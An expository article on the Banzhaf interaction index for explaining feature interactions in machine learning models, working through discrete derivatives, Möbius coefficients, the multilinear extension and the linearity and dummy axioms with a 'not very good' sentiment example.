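# The Banzhaf interaction index and the axioms that characterise it

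## What does it mean for features of a model to interact?

The Banzhaf interaction index measures how strongly a group of features jointly affects a machine learning model's output, beyond the features' separate effects. A feature is one piece of the input, such as a word in a sentence, a patch of an image, or a column in a table. The index comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what players can achieve in groups, and it extends the Banzhaf value, an older score for single players, to groups. Its defenders justify it by listing properties, called axioms, that a measure of joint effect should have and proving that only this index has them all.

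Many explanations of a model's predictions only score features individually. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, illustrate the problem with a film review that a classifier labelled negative: "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." The word "not" matters to that label, but it has no sentiment on its own, so its score in isolation should be near zero. It affects the prediction only in combination with "heartwarming" and "entertaining". Researchers now compute scores for combinations of features in a range of settings. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, list language modelling, the valuation of training data, and models that match images to text, where a patch of the picture may matter only together with a word of the caption.

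### From one prediction to a game

In cooperative game theory, a game is a function $v$ that gives a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of a set $N$ of $n$ players. The subset is called a coalition and the number its worth. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a model takes a complete input, so someone has to decide what it means for part of that input to be absent before the model can be treated as a game.

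The usual construction starts from a single input whose prediction needs explaining and treats each of its $n$ features as a player. For every subset $S$ of the features, $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ are kept and all the others are masked or replaced. This gives $2^n$ numbers, which describe the model's behaviour only around that input.

There are several ways to mask. *InstaSHAP* (2025) names three as the most popular:

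- Baseline masking replaces each missing feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or the feature's average.
- Marginal masking averages the model's output over replacement values from the data, without regard to the features that stay.
- Conditional masking also averages, but over the values that the missing features tend to take given the features that stay.

The baseline approach usually suits text models. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), for instance, represents an absent word with a placeholder, which can be a word outside the model's vocabulary or an embedding of zeros (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a word inside the model).

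The choice is not a mere technicality, because an interaction can come from the masking and not from the model. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work this out for a model that only adds its inputs. Take $F(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, and explain the input (1, 1). Keeping both features gives 2. Under conditional masking, keeping only $x_1$ gives 1.5, since the expected value of $x_2$ given $x_1 = 1$ is 0.5; keeping only $x_2$ gives 1.5 as well, and keeping neither gives 0. The pair is worth 2 while its members separately are worth 3 in total, so there is a joint effect of −1 in a model that does nothing but add. Baseline and marginal masking both give zero here. (The same choice also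 decides whether a feature that the model ignores counts as having no effect, which matters for the dummy axiom.)

The standard definition of a game requires the empty coalition to have value zero, $v(\emptyset) = 0$, but a model whose input features are all masked still outputs something, such as a classifier's general bias towards one label. We therefore subtract the all-masked output from every score, so that $v(S)$ measures how far the features in $S$ move the output from its value with no features. The subtraction does not change any of the interaction measures below, because they are all built from differences, in which a constant cancels.

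### A three-word example

Suppose a sentiment model scores favourable text positively and unfavourable text negatively, and we want to explain its score for the phrase "not very good". We number the features 1 = not, 2 = very, 3 = good, and write $v(13)$ for $v(\{1,3\})$. The scores below are invented, with $v(\emptyset)$ already subtracted.

| Subset kept | Words the model receives | $v$ |
|---|---|---|
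| ∅ | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | not | 0 |
| 2 | very | 0 |
| 3 | good | 4 |
| 12 | not very | 0 |
| 13 | not … good | −4 |
| 23 | very good | 6 |
| 123 | not very good | −3 |

The scores match what the words mean in ordinary English. "Very" strengthens "good", "not" reverses it, and "not very good" is a slightly milder complaint than "not good". Without "good", the other two words have nothing to strengthen or reverse, so the score stays at zero.

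### Discrete derivatives

The basic tool for measuring joint effects is the discrete derivative, written $\Delta_S v(T)$: the joint effect of the features in $S$ when the features in $T$ are already present (and $T$ contains none of $S$). For a single feature $i$ it is simply the change in output when that feature joins,

$$\Delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup i) - v(T),$$

which game theorists also call the marginal contribution of $i$ to $T$. In the example, "not" contributes 0 to the empty set and $-4 - 4 = -8$ to "good".

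For two features $i$ and $j$ the discrete derivative is

$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = \big[v(T \cup ij) + v(T)\big] - \big[v(T \cup i) + v(T \cup j)\big].$$

If $T$ is empty, this is $v(ij) - v(i) - v(j)$, the value of the two features together minus the sum of their separate values. For any other $T$, the comparison is the same but starts from $T$. Rearranging gives $\Delta_{ij} v(T) = \Delta_i v(T \cup j) - \Delta_i v(T)$, which is the amount by which the presence of $j$ changes the contribution of $i$. Swapping $i$ and $j$ gives the same number, so it does not matter which feature is treated as modifying the other.

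Now apply this to "not" and "good". Without "very",

$$\Delta_{13} v(\emptyset) = v(13) - v(1) - v(3) + v(\emptyset) = -4 - 0 - 4 + 0 = -8,$$

and with "very" already in place,

$$\Delta_{13} v(2) = v(123) - v(12) - v(23) + v(2) = -3 - 0 - 6 + 0 = -9.$$

The same two words in the same phrase have two different joint effects, depending on a third word. "Not" and "very" make the point more sharply. Their discrete derivative is 0 when "good" is absent, and $v(123) - v(13) - v(23) + v(3) = -3 + 4 - 6 + 4 = -1$ when it is present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives this kind of case, two players who merely add up until another one arrives, as a reason for not judging an interaction in isolation. Anyone who wants one number for a pair therefore has to average over the contexts $T$, and has to decide how much weight each context gets. (The Banzhaf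 interaction index gives them all the same weight.)

Three features work the same way, one level up. The discrete derivative of $\{i,j,k\}$ is the change in the joint effect of $i$ and $j$ when $k$ joins:

$$\Delta_{ijk} v(T) = \Delta_{ij} v(T \cup k) - \Delta_{ij} v(T).$$

For the whole phrase this is $-9 - (-8) = -1$. Starting from the pair "very" and "good" gives the same answer, since their joint effect is 2 without "not" and 1 with it. In general, for a set $S$ of any size $s$, with $\ell$ the size of $L$,

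$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-\ell}\, v(T \cup L).$$

For a nonempty $S$, half of the terms have a plus sign and half have a minus sign, so subtracting $v(\emptyset)$ from every score does not change the sum.

For a pair of features, a positive value means that they do more together than the sum of what they do apart, and a negative value means that they do less. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006), in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, call these cases complementarity and redundancy. In a model, however, a negative value doesn't always mean redundancy in the everyday sense. Two near-synonyms might each score 4 alone and 5 together, which gives a joint effect of −3, and these words are redundant in that sense. The −8 for "not" and "good" comes from a reversal. The discrete derivative doesn't distinguish these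 cases, so one has to look at the scores themselves. Its sign also isn't the sign of the sentiment, and it can be negative even when two words reinforce each other, as it would be for an intensifier next to an insult.

For a pair, $\Delta_{ij} v(T) = 0$ means that the two features' effects add up in the context $T$, but the features may still interact in another context, as "not" and "very" do. For three or more features, a zero doesn't even rule out interactions between some of them in the same context. If the model scored the full phrase at −2 instead of −3, the three-way derivative would be 0, but "not" and "good" would still have a joint effect of −8, with or without "very". Fujimoto and colleagues state explicitly that a zero indicates no *simultaneous* interaction among the features in $S$ in the presence of $T$, which is not the same as no interaction among them.

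### Möbius coefficients and unanimity games

The discrete derivative at the empty set has a special role. The number $m(S) = \Delta_S v(\emptyset)$ is the Möbius coefficient of $S$, and economists know it as the Harsanyi dividend. It is the part of the output that appears only when all of $S$ is present, after subtracting everything that smaller subsets of $S$ already account for. In the example,

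$$m(3) = 4, \quad m(13) = -8, \quad m(23) = 2, \quad m(123) = -1,$$

and all the others are 0. Adding up the coefficients of every subset of $T$ gives back the worth of $T$:

$$v(T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} m(S).$$

For the full phrase, the coefficients sum to $4 - 8 + 2 - 1 = -3$, which matches its score. The list of coefficients contains the same information as the table of scores, but sorts it by the group of words responsible. "Good" adds 4. If "good" is present, "not" subtracts 8 and "very" adds 2. When all three words occur, there is a further correction of −1.

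The coefficients also explain why the joint effect of "not" and "good" depends on context. Every discrete derivative is a sum of Möbius coefficients, $\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} m(S \cup L)$. For "not" and "good", the derivative is $m(13) = -8$ without "very" and $m(13) + m(123) = -9$ with it. Adding a feature to the context brings the coefficients of larger groups into the sum.

Another way to write the same decomposition uses the simplest games there are. The unanimity game $u_T$, for a nonempty coalition $T$, is worth 1 when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is $m(T) = 1$, so it is a game with a single joint effect and nothing else. The sentiment game is then

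$$v = 4u_{3} - 8u_{13} + 2u_{23} - u_{123}.$$

Any game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ can be written as such a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. This matters for axioms because, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap*, if a measure of interaction respects weighted sums of games, then its values on the unanimity games determine its values on every game. There are $2^n - 1$ unanimity games, or seven for the three-word phrase.

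### The Shapley and Banzhaf values of a single feature

Before groups, there is the more familiar problem of one score per feature. A feature's contribution varies with context too, and the two best-known scores are both averages of $\Delta_i v(T)$ over the subsets $T$ that do not contain $i$. They differ in the weights. With $t$ for the size of $T$, the Shapley value is

$$\phi^{\mathrm{Sh}}(i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{t}^{-1} \Delta_i v(T),$$

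and the Banzhaf value is

$$\phi^{\mathrm{B}}(i) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus i} \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\, \Delta_i v(T).$$

The Shapley value gives equal weight to each size of context and divides that weight equally among the contexts of that size. It is also the average contribution of $i$ when the features arrive one by one in a random order. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to each context, as if a fair coin decided separately whether each of the other features is present. Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 as what Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. Its use in cost sharing came later, with a proposal that *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* (Shubik, 1984) dates to 1962. The Banzhaf value came from the study of voting, where Lionel Penrose in 1946 and the lawyer John Banzhaf in 1965 used the idea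 to measure how often one member's vote decides the result.

With three features, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty context, 1/6 for each context of one feature and 1/3 for the context of two features. The Banzhaf weights are all 1/4.

| Feature | Contribution alone | With one other word | With both others | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 (very), −8 (good) | −9 | −4.33 | −4.25 |
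| very | 0 | 0 (not), 2 (good) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| good | 4 | −4 (not), 6 (very) | −3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The Shapley values add up to −3, the worth of the full phrase. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and the Banzhaf values lack it because they add up to −2.75. The difference comes from the three-way Möbius coefficient of −1. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the members of its group, so each word receives −1/3 from this one. The Banzhaf value instead gives each member the coefficient multiplied by the share of contexts in which the rest of the group is present. For a group of three that share is 1/4, so the words receive −0.75 in total, which leaves −0.25 unassigned. For pairs the share is 1/2, so the two values agree.

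"Very" and "good" tie on either measure, even though "good" is the only word in the phrase with any sentiment of its own. They tie because "good" starts with 4 and loses all of it to its half of the −8 it shares with "not", which leaves it with the same small remainder as "very". The arithmetic is correct, but nobody could tell from the three values that one large joint effect is mostly responsible for them. Seeing that effect requires a score for the pair "not" and "good" itself, which is computed from the pair's two discrete derivatives, −8 and −9.

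## How is the Banzhaf interaction index defined?

The Banzhaf interaction index of "not" and "good" is the plain average of those two derivatives, −8.5. For a coalition $S$ of $s$ features, in a game with $n$ features altogether, the formula is

$$I_B(v,S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T).$$

The sum runs over every context $T$, meaning every subset of the features outside $S$. Each of those $n-s$ features is either present or absent, so there are $2^{n-s}$ contexts, and dividing by that number turns the sum into an average. If $S$ is a single feature, the formula is the Banzhaf value. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games*, concede that a lone player has nothing to interact with, but they define its "interaction" as its value so that one formula covers coalitions of every size.

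Because every context has the same weight, the index is also an expected value. As with the Banzhaf value, a fair coin decides whether each feature outside $S$ is present, and the index is the joint effect of $S$ that one should expect in the resulting context. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, describe it in this way, as the expected marginal contribution of $S$ to a set drawn uniformly at random. (The coin need not be fair. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) defines a weighted version in which every other feature is present with some probability $p$, and $p = 1/2$ gives the ordinary index.)

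The coin flips matter more as the input gets longer. In a text of 20 words, a pair has 18 other words around it, which gives 262,144 contexts. About 90% of these contain between 6 and 12 of the other words. Only one contains all 18, so the pair's joint effect in the complete text has a weight of 1/262,144 in the average. The index therefore describes the pair's joint effect when roughly half of the other words are missing. Anyone who only wants the joint effect in the complete text can compute the single derivative $\Delta_S v(N \setminus S)$ instead.

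### The scores for "not very good"

With three features, each pair has two contexts and the full phrase has one.

| Words | Joint effect in each context | $I_B$ |
|---|---|---|
| not, good | −8 without "very", −9 with it | −8.5 |
| very, good | 2 without "not", 1 with it | 1.5 |
| not, very | 0 without "good", −1 with it | −0.5 |
| not, very, good | −1 (there are no other words) | −1 |

The single words keep their Banzhaf values: −4.25 for "not", and 0.75 each for "very" and "good".

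The −8.5 for "not" and "good" is by far the largest number in magnitude, because "not" reverses the effect of "good". In *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, Marichal and Roubens (1999) interpret a pair's score as one player's average contribution when the other is present, minus its average contribution when the other is absent. Without "not", the word "good" adds 4 or 6 to the score, which averages 5. With "not", it adds −4 or −3, which averages −3.5. The difference is −8.5. The 0.75 for "good" is the midpoint of the two averages, since the word is strongly positive in half of the contexts and fairly strongly negative in the other half.

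The Banzhaf interaction index of "very" and "good" is 1.5 because "very" strengthens "good". The Banzhaf value of "very" alone is half of that, 0.75, because "very" has no effect in the half of the contexts where "good" is missing.

The −0.5 for "not" and "very" is harder to interpret because it averages two different joint effects, 0 without "good" and −1 with it. Someone who saw only this number might think that "not" and "very" interact weakly on their own, when they interact only if "good" is present.

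For the full phrase there is nothing left to average over, so $I_B(v,123)$ equals the Möbius coefficient $m(123) = -1$.

Averaging can also hide an interaction completely. Suppose two words had a joint effect of −4 without a third word and 4 with it. Their index would be 0, although they interact strongly in both contexts. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore interpret a zero as no simultaneous interaction *on average*. The interaction would still show up in the index of all three words, which would be 4 − (−4) = 8.

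### The index in terms of Möbius coefficients

There is a second formula for the index, which Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens (2000), in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, credit to earlier work by Roubens. To derive it, write each discrete derivative as its sum of Möbius coefficients, $\sum_{L \subseteq T} m(S \cup L)$, and average over all contexts $T$. The coefficient $m(S \cup L)$ enters the sum only when the context contains the whole of $L$. If $L$ has $\ell$ features, a context chosen by fair coins contains all of them with probability $1/2^{\ell}$, so the coefficient enters the average with exactly that weight. Writing $T$ for the whole group $S \cup L$ from here on, so that $\ell = t - s$, gives

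$$I_B(v,S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{1}{2^{t-s}}\, m(T).$$

The index of a group is therefore its own Möbius coefficient, plus half the coefficient of every group with one more feature, plus a quarter for every group with two more, and so on. With $m(3) = 4$, $m(13) = -8$, $m(23) = 2$ and $m(123) = -1$, the pairs come out as

$$I_B(v,13) = -8 - \tfrac{1}{2} = -8.5, \qquad I_B(v,23) = 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 1.5, \qquad I_B(v,12) = 0 - \tfrac{1}{2} = -0.5,$$

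and the value of "good" is $4 - \tfrac{8}{2} + \tfrac{2}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.75$. All of these agree with the averages above. The formula also makes it obvious where the −0.5 comes from. The pair "not" and "very" has a coefficient of zero, and its entire score is half of the three-way coefficient.

In a unanimity game $u_T$, every nonempty subset $S$ of $T$ has index $1/2^{t-s}$, and every coalition not contained in $T$ has index 0. For example, in $u_{123}$ the full group has index 1, each pair 1/2 and each single feature 1/4. A joint effect that involves ten features beyond $S$ contributes less than a thousandth of its size to the index of $S$.

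It is possible to skip the derivatives and the coefficients and write the index directly in terms of the model's scores:

$$I_B(v,S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \setminus T|}\, v(T).$$

Every one of the $2^n$ scores appears once, and all have the same weight apart from the sign, which is negative when an odd number of the features in $S$ is missing. For "not" and "good", the scores with both words or neither count as positive and the others as negative. That makes $(0 + 0 - 4 - 3) - (0 + 4 + 0 + 6) = -17$, and half of this is −8.5. (Since each score enters the index of every group, a single batch of model runs can serve to estimate all of the indices.)

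### The multilinear extension

So far a feature has been either present or absent. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced a function that fills in everything between. Give each feature $i$ a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. The corners of the cube, where every $x_i$ is 0 or 1, correspond to the coalitions. The multilinear extension of the game is

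$$g(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} v(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i \prod_{i \notin T} (1 - x_i).$$

At the corner that belongs to a coalition, all terms but one vanish and $g$ equals that coalition's worth. At other points, $x_i$ can be interpreted as the probability that player $i$ is present, independently of the others, as Casajus, Kohl and Näther (2013) explain in their lecture notes *Applied Cooperative Game Theory*. Multiplying the two products then gives the probability that exactly the coalition $T$ forms, so $g(x)$ is the expected worth of a random coalition.

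The Möbius coefficients give a shorter expression. Each $m(T)$ enters with the probability that all of $T$ is present, so

$$g(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} m(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i.$$

For the three-word phrase this is

$$g(x) = 4x_3 - 8x_1x_3 + 2x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3.$$

No variable appears with a power above one, so along any single $x_i$ the function is a straight line. The slope of a straight line is the difference between its values at 1 and at 0. The partial derivative of $g$ with respect to $x_i$ is thus the expected worth with $i$ present minus the expected worth with $i$ absent, in other words the expected marginal contribution of $i$. Differentiating again with respect to $x_j$ gives the expected value of $\Delta_{ij} v(T)$. Continuing through all the features of $S$ gives the expected value of $\Delta_S v(T)$, where each feature $j$ outside $S$ belongs to $T$ with probability $x_j$.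 At the centre of the cube all of these probabilities are one half, and this expected value is the Banzhaf interaction index:

$$I_B(v,S) = \frac{\partial^s g}{\partial x_{i_1} \cdots \partial x_{i_s}} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \dots, \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad S = \{i_1, \dots, i_s\}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $x_1$ and $x_3$, the variables for "not" and "good", gives $-8 - x_2$. This is −8 if "very" is certainly absent, −9 if it is certainly present, and −8.5 at the centre. The derivative for "very" and "good" is $2 - x_1$, which is 1.5 at the centre, and the derivative for "not" and "very" is $-x_3$, which is −0.5 there. The derivative with respect to all three variables is −1 everywhere.

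Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the Banzhaf value* that a single player's Banzhaf value is the first derivative of the multilinear extension at the midpoint of the cube. He used the extension to approximate Banzhaf values for the electoral college, where there are too many coalitions of states to list. Grabisch and Roubens stated the corresponding result for groups of any size.

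Grabisch and colleagues add that the index is also the average of the same derivative over the entire cube. In the example, $-8 - x_2$ averages −8.5 when $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The result would be the same if each feature had its own unknown probability of being present, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so the one half does not have to be an assumption about how often features are present.

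### Recovering the game from its indices

The indices of all coalitions together contain the same information as the game. To state this neatly, Grabisch and colleagues also apply the formula to the empty set. Since $\Delta_\emptyset v(T)$ is $v(T)$, the result $I_B(v,\emptyset)$ is the average of all the scores, which for the phrase is $(4 - 4 + 6 - 3)/8 = 0.375$. This average provides a starting level and doesn't measure an interaction.

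Like any polynomial, $g$ has an exact Taylor expansion around the centre of the cube, and the coefficients of that expansion are the derivatives at the centre, which are the indices:

$$g(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} I_B(v,T) \prod_{i \in T} \left(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

At a corner, each factor is $+\tfrac{1}{2}$ for a feature that is present and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for one that is absent. The worth of any coalition $S$ is therefore

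$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} \frac{(-1)^{|T \setminus S|}}{2^t}\, I_B(v,T).$$

For the full phrase all the signs are positive. The average score is 0.375, the three single values sum to −2.75, the three pairs sum to −7.5, and the triple is −1, so

$$v(123) = 0.375 - \frac{2.75}{2} - \frac{7.5}{4} - \frac{1}{8} = -3.$$

The score for "good" alone comes from the same eight numbers with different signs, and it is 4 as it should be.

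The empty set's index is needed to recover the game only if $v(\emptyset)$ is unknown. Adding a constant to every score changes $I_B(v,\emptyset)$ and no other index, so the other indices determine the game only up to that constant. When $v(\emptyset) = 0$, as in this example, we can solve the formula for $v(\emptyset)$ to find the missing index. Fujimoto and colleagues work with games where $v(\emptyset) = 0$ and find that the indices of the nonempty coalitions are enough to determine the game.

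A partial list loses information. For example, a second model that only adds its inputs, with −4.25 for "not", 0.75 for "very" and 0.75 for "good", has the same three Banzhaf values as the sentiment model. But it would score "good" at 0.75 instead of 4, and the full phrase at −2.75 instead of −3. The pair scores distinguish the two models, because they are all zero in the additive model. With 20 features, the complete list has more than a million entries, so users normally use only the small groups, which provide an approximation.

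### From games to decision aid to machine learning

The first index of this kind had Shapley weights, and it applied only to pairs. Fujimoto and colleagues trace it to a section of Owen's 1972 paper. (For three features, these weights give the same pair scores as the Banzhaf weights, because both are 1/2 for each context. With four or more features they can differ.)

The idea attracted little notice. Grabisch and Roubens wrote in 1999 that, as far as they knew, nobody had considered interaction in cooperative game theory, although they cite the same paper by Owen for the multilinear extension. By then the idea had reappeared in multiattribute utility theory, which studies choices between options that differ in several respects. Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda had used that theory to arrive at an index for pairs, which they presented at a Japanese symposium on fuzzy systems in 1993. Marichal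 and Roubens show that its weights are again the Shapley weights. Michel Grabisch later extended the index to groups of any size, and the result is now known as the Shapley interaction index.

Marc Roubens introduced the Banzhaf version in 1996 at a meeting in Brussels of a European working group on multicriteria decision aid. The "players" in that field are the criteria for a decision, such as the price, comfort and running costs of a car. Fujimoto (2014), in *Cooperative Game as Non-Additive Measure*, explains that $v(S)$ then stands for the importance of a group of criteria. Two criteria that largely overlap are together less important than the sum of their separate weights, so their interaction is negative. According to Grabisch and colleagues, practitioners often assumed that their criteria were independent because they had no suitable tool for modelling dependence. Roubens replaced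 the Shapley weights with equal weights for all contexts and defined the index for groups of any size from the start, so his formula is the one at the top of this section.

Patel and colleagues proposed the same formula in 2020 to explain machine learning models, using a game with baseline masking. In one of their examples, a model rejects a loan application, and improving only the applicant's low income or only their high debt would not change the decision. Suppose that these are the only two features, that each is enough for a rejection, and that the model accepts the baseline applicant. If a rejection counts as 1 and an acceptance as 0, each feature is worth 1 alone and the two together are also worth 1. The index of the pair is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, which reflects their redundancy, and each feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/2. Measuring only the effect of changing one feature in the actual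 application would give both features zero.

Another example is a film review that ends by calling the film "not a bad movie", which a model classifies as positive. LIME is a popular method that gives each feature one score by fitting a simple model around the input. It assigned strongly negative scores to both "not" and "bad", even though together they make the phrase favourable.

The players also don't have to be parts of an input. Thies and colleagues point out that in data valuation the players are the examples in a training set, and $v(S)$ measures the performance, such as test accuracy, of a model trained only on the examples in $S$. A negative index for two examples means that, averaged over the possible training sets, adding both improves the model by less than the sum of the improvements from adding each one alone.

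## What do the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms require?

An interaction index is any rule that gives a number $I(v,S)$ to every nonempty coalition $S$ in every game $v$. Most such rules measure nothing of interest, and axioms help exclude them. Grabisch and Roubens begin with three axioms (linearity, dummy and symmetry), which they adapt from Robert Weber's work on the values of single players. Fujimoto and colleagues restate the consequences as a theorem in which each axiom further narrows the possible formulas. An index that satisfies all three must be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the sets.

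### Linearity

Take two games $v$ and $w$ on the same features. Multiply all the scores of $v$ by a number $\alpha$, multiply all the scores of $w$ by a number $\beta$, and add the results coalition by coalition. This gives a new game, $\alpha v + \beta w$. The linearity axiom requires that the index of every coalition follow the same recipe:

$$I(\alpha v + \beta w, S) = \alpha I(v,S) + \beta I(w,S).$$

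To see what this implies, let $e_T$ be the game in which the coalition $T$ is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Any game is a sum of such games, $v = \sum_T v(T)\, e_T$, where $T$ runs over the nonempty coalitions. Linearity then gives

$$I(v,S) = \sum_{T} a_T^S\, v(T), \qquad a_T^S = I(e_T, S).$$

Linearity requires the index to be a weighted sum of the model's scores, with the same weights for every model. For the pair "not" and "good" in the phrase "not very good", the Banzhaf weights are $+\tfrac12$ on the scores of "very", "not … good" and the full phrase, and $-\tfrac12$ on the scores of "not", "good", "not very" and "very good".

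Linearity excludes any rule whose weights depend on the scores. For example, a linear rule can't report a pair's largest joint effect over all contexts, or leave out contexts in which the model has low confidence in its answer. Linearity doesn't determine what the weights are, so a rule that gives every coalition 100 times the score of "not" would satisfy it.

Linearity is mainly useful in practice for explaining models that are sums of smaller models. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) states that, for single features, the values for a linear ensemble are the values for its members, combined with the same weights as the models. Suppose we average the sentiment model with a cruder one that always adds −2 for "not", 0 for "very" and 3 for "good". The crude model has no interactions, so its index for "not" and "good" is 0. The index for the averaged model is then $(-8.5 + 0)/2 = -4.25$, which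 we can calculate without running the averaged model on any subset of the words.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) uses linearity to compute Shapley and Banzhaf interaction values for decision trees. It represents a model as a weighted sum of simple logical conditions, each of which holds only when certain features are present and others absent. The model's interaction values are then the weighted sum of the values for each condition, so a formula for a single condition is enough.

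The scores for an average of models are the average of the models' scores only if $v$ is linear in the model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* therefore lists linear removal of features among the conditions of a general result on explanation methods. Masking with a baseline is linear, and so is averaging over replacement values if all the models use the same distribution. But if $v(S)$ were the model's squared error instead of its output, the scores for an average of two models would not be the average of their scores. Linearity also doesn't cover an ensemble that takes a majority vote, because the ensemble isn't a sum of its members.

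### The output scale

The choice of scale for the output is a related problem. Many classifiers compute log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$, and then convert them into a probability. Linearity allows a change of units, such as from fractions to percentages, because that multiplies all scores by the same number. The conversion from log-odds to probabilities isn't linear, so the axiom gives no relation between the indices on the two scales. Consider two favourable words that each add 2 to the log-odds:

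| Scale | Neither word | First only | Second only | Both | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The two words have no interaction in log-odds but a substantial negative one in probabilities. The first word raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, which leaves little room for the second to raise it further. The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales. If both words together gave log-odds of 5, it would be +1 in log-odds but about −0.27 in probabilities.

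Both calculations are correct, and which one to use depends on the purpose. Log-odds are better for understanding how the model combines its evidence, while someone who cares about the probability that users will see should work with probabilities. The scale also matters when explaining an ensemble piece by piece. A gradient-boosted classifier typically adds its trees' outputs in log-odds, so we can add the trees' indices on that scale but not on the probability scale.

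### The dummy axiom

A dummy feature is one that adds the same amount to every coalition, so that $v(T \cup i) = v(T) + v(i)$ for every $T$ that does not contain $i$. Grabisch and Roubens reason that nobody has anything to gain or lose by cooperating with such a player, and so it should have no interaction with anyone. The axiom has two parts. If $i$ is a dummy feature, then

- its value is the amount that it adds, $I(v,i) = v(i)$, and
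- every larger group that contains it has index zero, $I(v, S \cup i) = 0$ for every nonempty $S$ without $i$.

None of the three words in "not very good" is a dummy. For example, "very" adds 0 to the empty set and to "not", but 2 to "good". If we extend the phrase to "not very good, thanks" and "thanks" adds 1 to every score, then "thanks" is a dummy. The dummy axiom requires "thanks" to have a value of 1 and every group that combines it with other words to have an index of 0.

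The dummy axiom constrains the weights for all games, although it only concerns games with a dummy feature. Linearity makes the weights the same for every game, so whatever the dummy axiom implies about them also applies when the model we want to explain has no dummy feature.

To see this, return to the three-word phrase and the pair "not" and "good", and write $a_T$ for the weight on $v(T)$ in the pair's index. There are seven weights, one for each nonempty coalition. The useful special games are the unanimity games $u_T$, worth 1 only when all of $T$ is present. A feature outside $T$ makes no difference in $u_T$, so it is a dummy that adds zero. If "not" or "good" is outside $T$, the index of the pair in $u_T$ therefore has to be zero. This index is simply the sum of the weights on all coalitions that contain $T$, which gives five equations:

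$$
\begin{aligned}
u_{23}:&\quad a_{23} + a_{123} = 0\\
u_{12}:&\quad a_{12} + a_{123} = 0\\
u_{2}:&\quad a_{2} + a_{12} + a_{23} + a_{123} = 0\\
u_{1}:&\quad a_{1} + a_{12} + a_{13} + a_{123} = 0\\
u_{3}:&\quad a_{3} + a_{13} + a_{23} + a_{123} = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

From the first two, $a_{12}$ and $a_{23}$ both equal $-a_{123}$. Substituting this into the others gives $a_2 = a_{123}$ and $a_1 = a_3 = -a_{13}$. Only $a_{13}$ and $a_{123}$ remain free, and the index of the pair is

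$$I(v,13) = a_{13}\,[v(13) - v(1) - v(3)] + a_{123}\,[v(123) - v(12) - v(23) + v(2)].$$

The brackets are the pair's two discrete derivatives, $\Delta_{13}v(\emptyset) = -8$ and $\Delta_{13}v(2) = -9$. Nothing in the axioms mentioned differences, but the alternating signs follow from them anyway. (The score $v(\emptyset)$ is missing from the first bracket because it is zero in every game.)

Grabisch and Roubens prove the general case in the same way. They start from the set of all features and work down through smaller coalitions, and they find that removing a member of $S$ from a coalition always reverses the sign of its weight. The result for a coalition $S$ of any size is

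$$I(v,S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} p_T^S\, \Delta_S v(T),$$

where $p_T^S$ is the weight on the score of $T \cup S$. For a pair of words in a text of 20, this reduces the number of free weights from 1,048,575 to 262,144, one for each context.

Conversely, every formula of this kind gives zero to a group of two or more that contains a dummy. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* uses the fact that a group's derivative is the change in the joint effect of the other members when a member $i$ joins the context. If $i$ is a dummy, adding it changes every score by the same constant, which cancels, so the derivative is zero.

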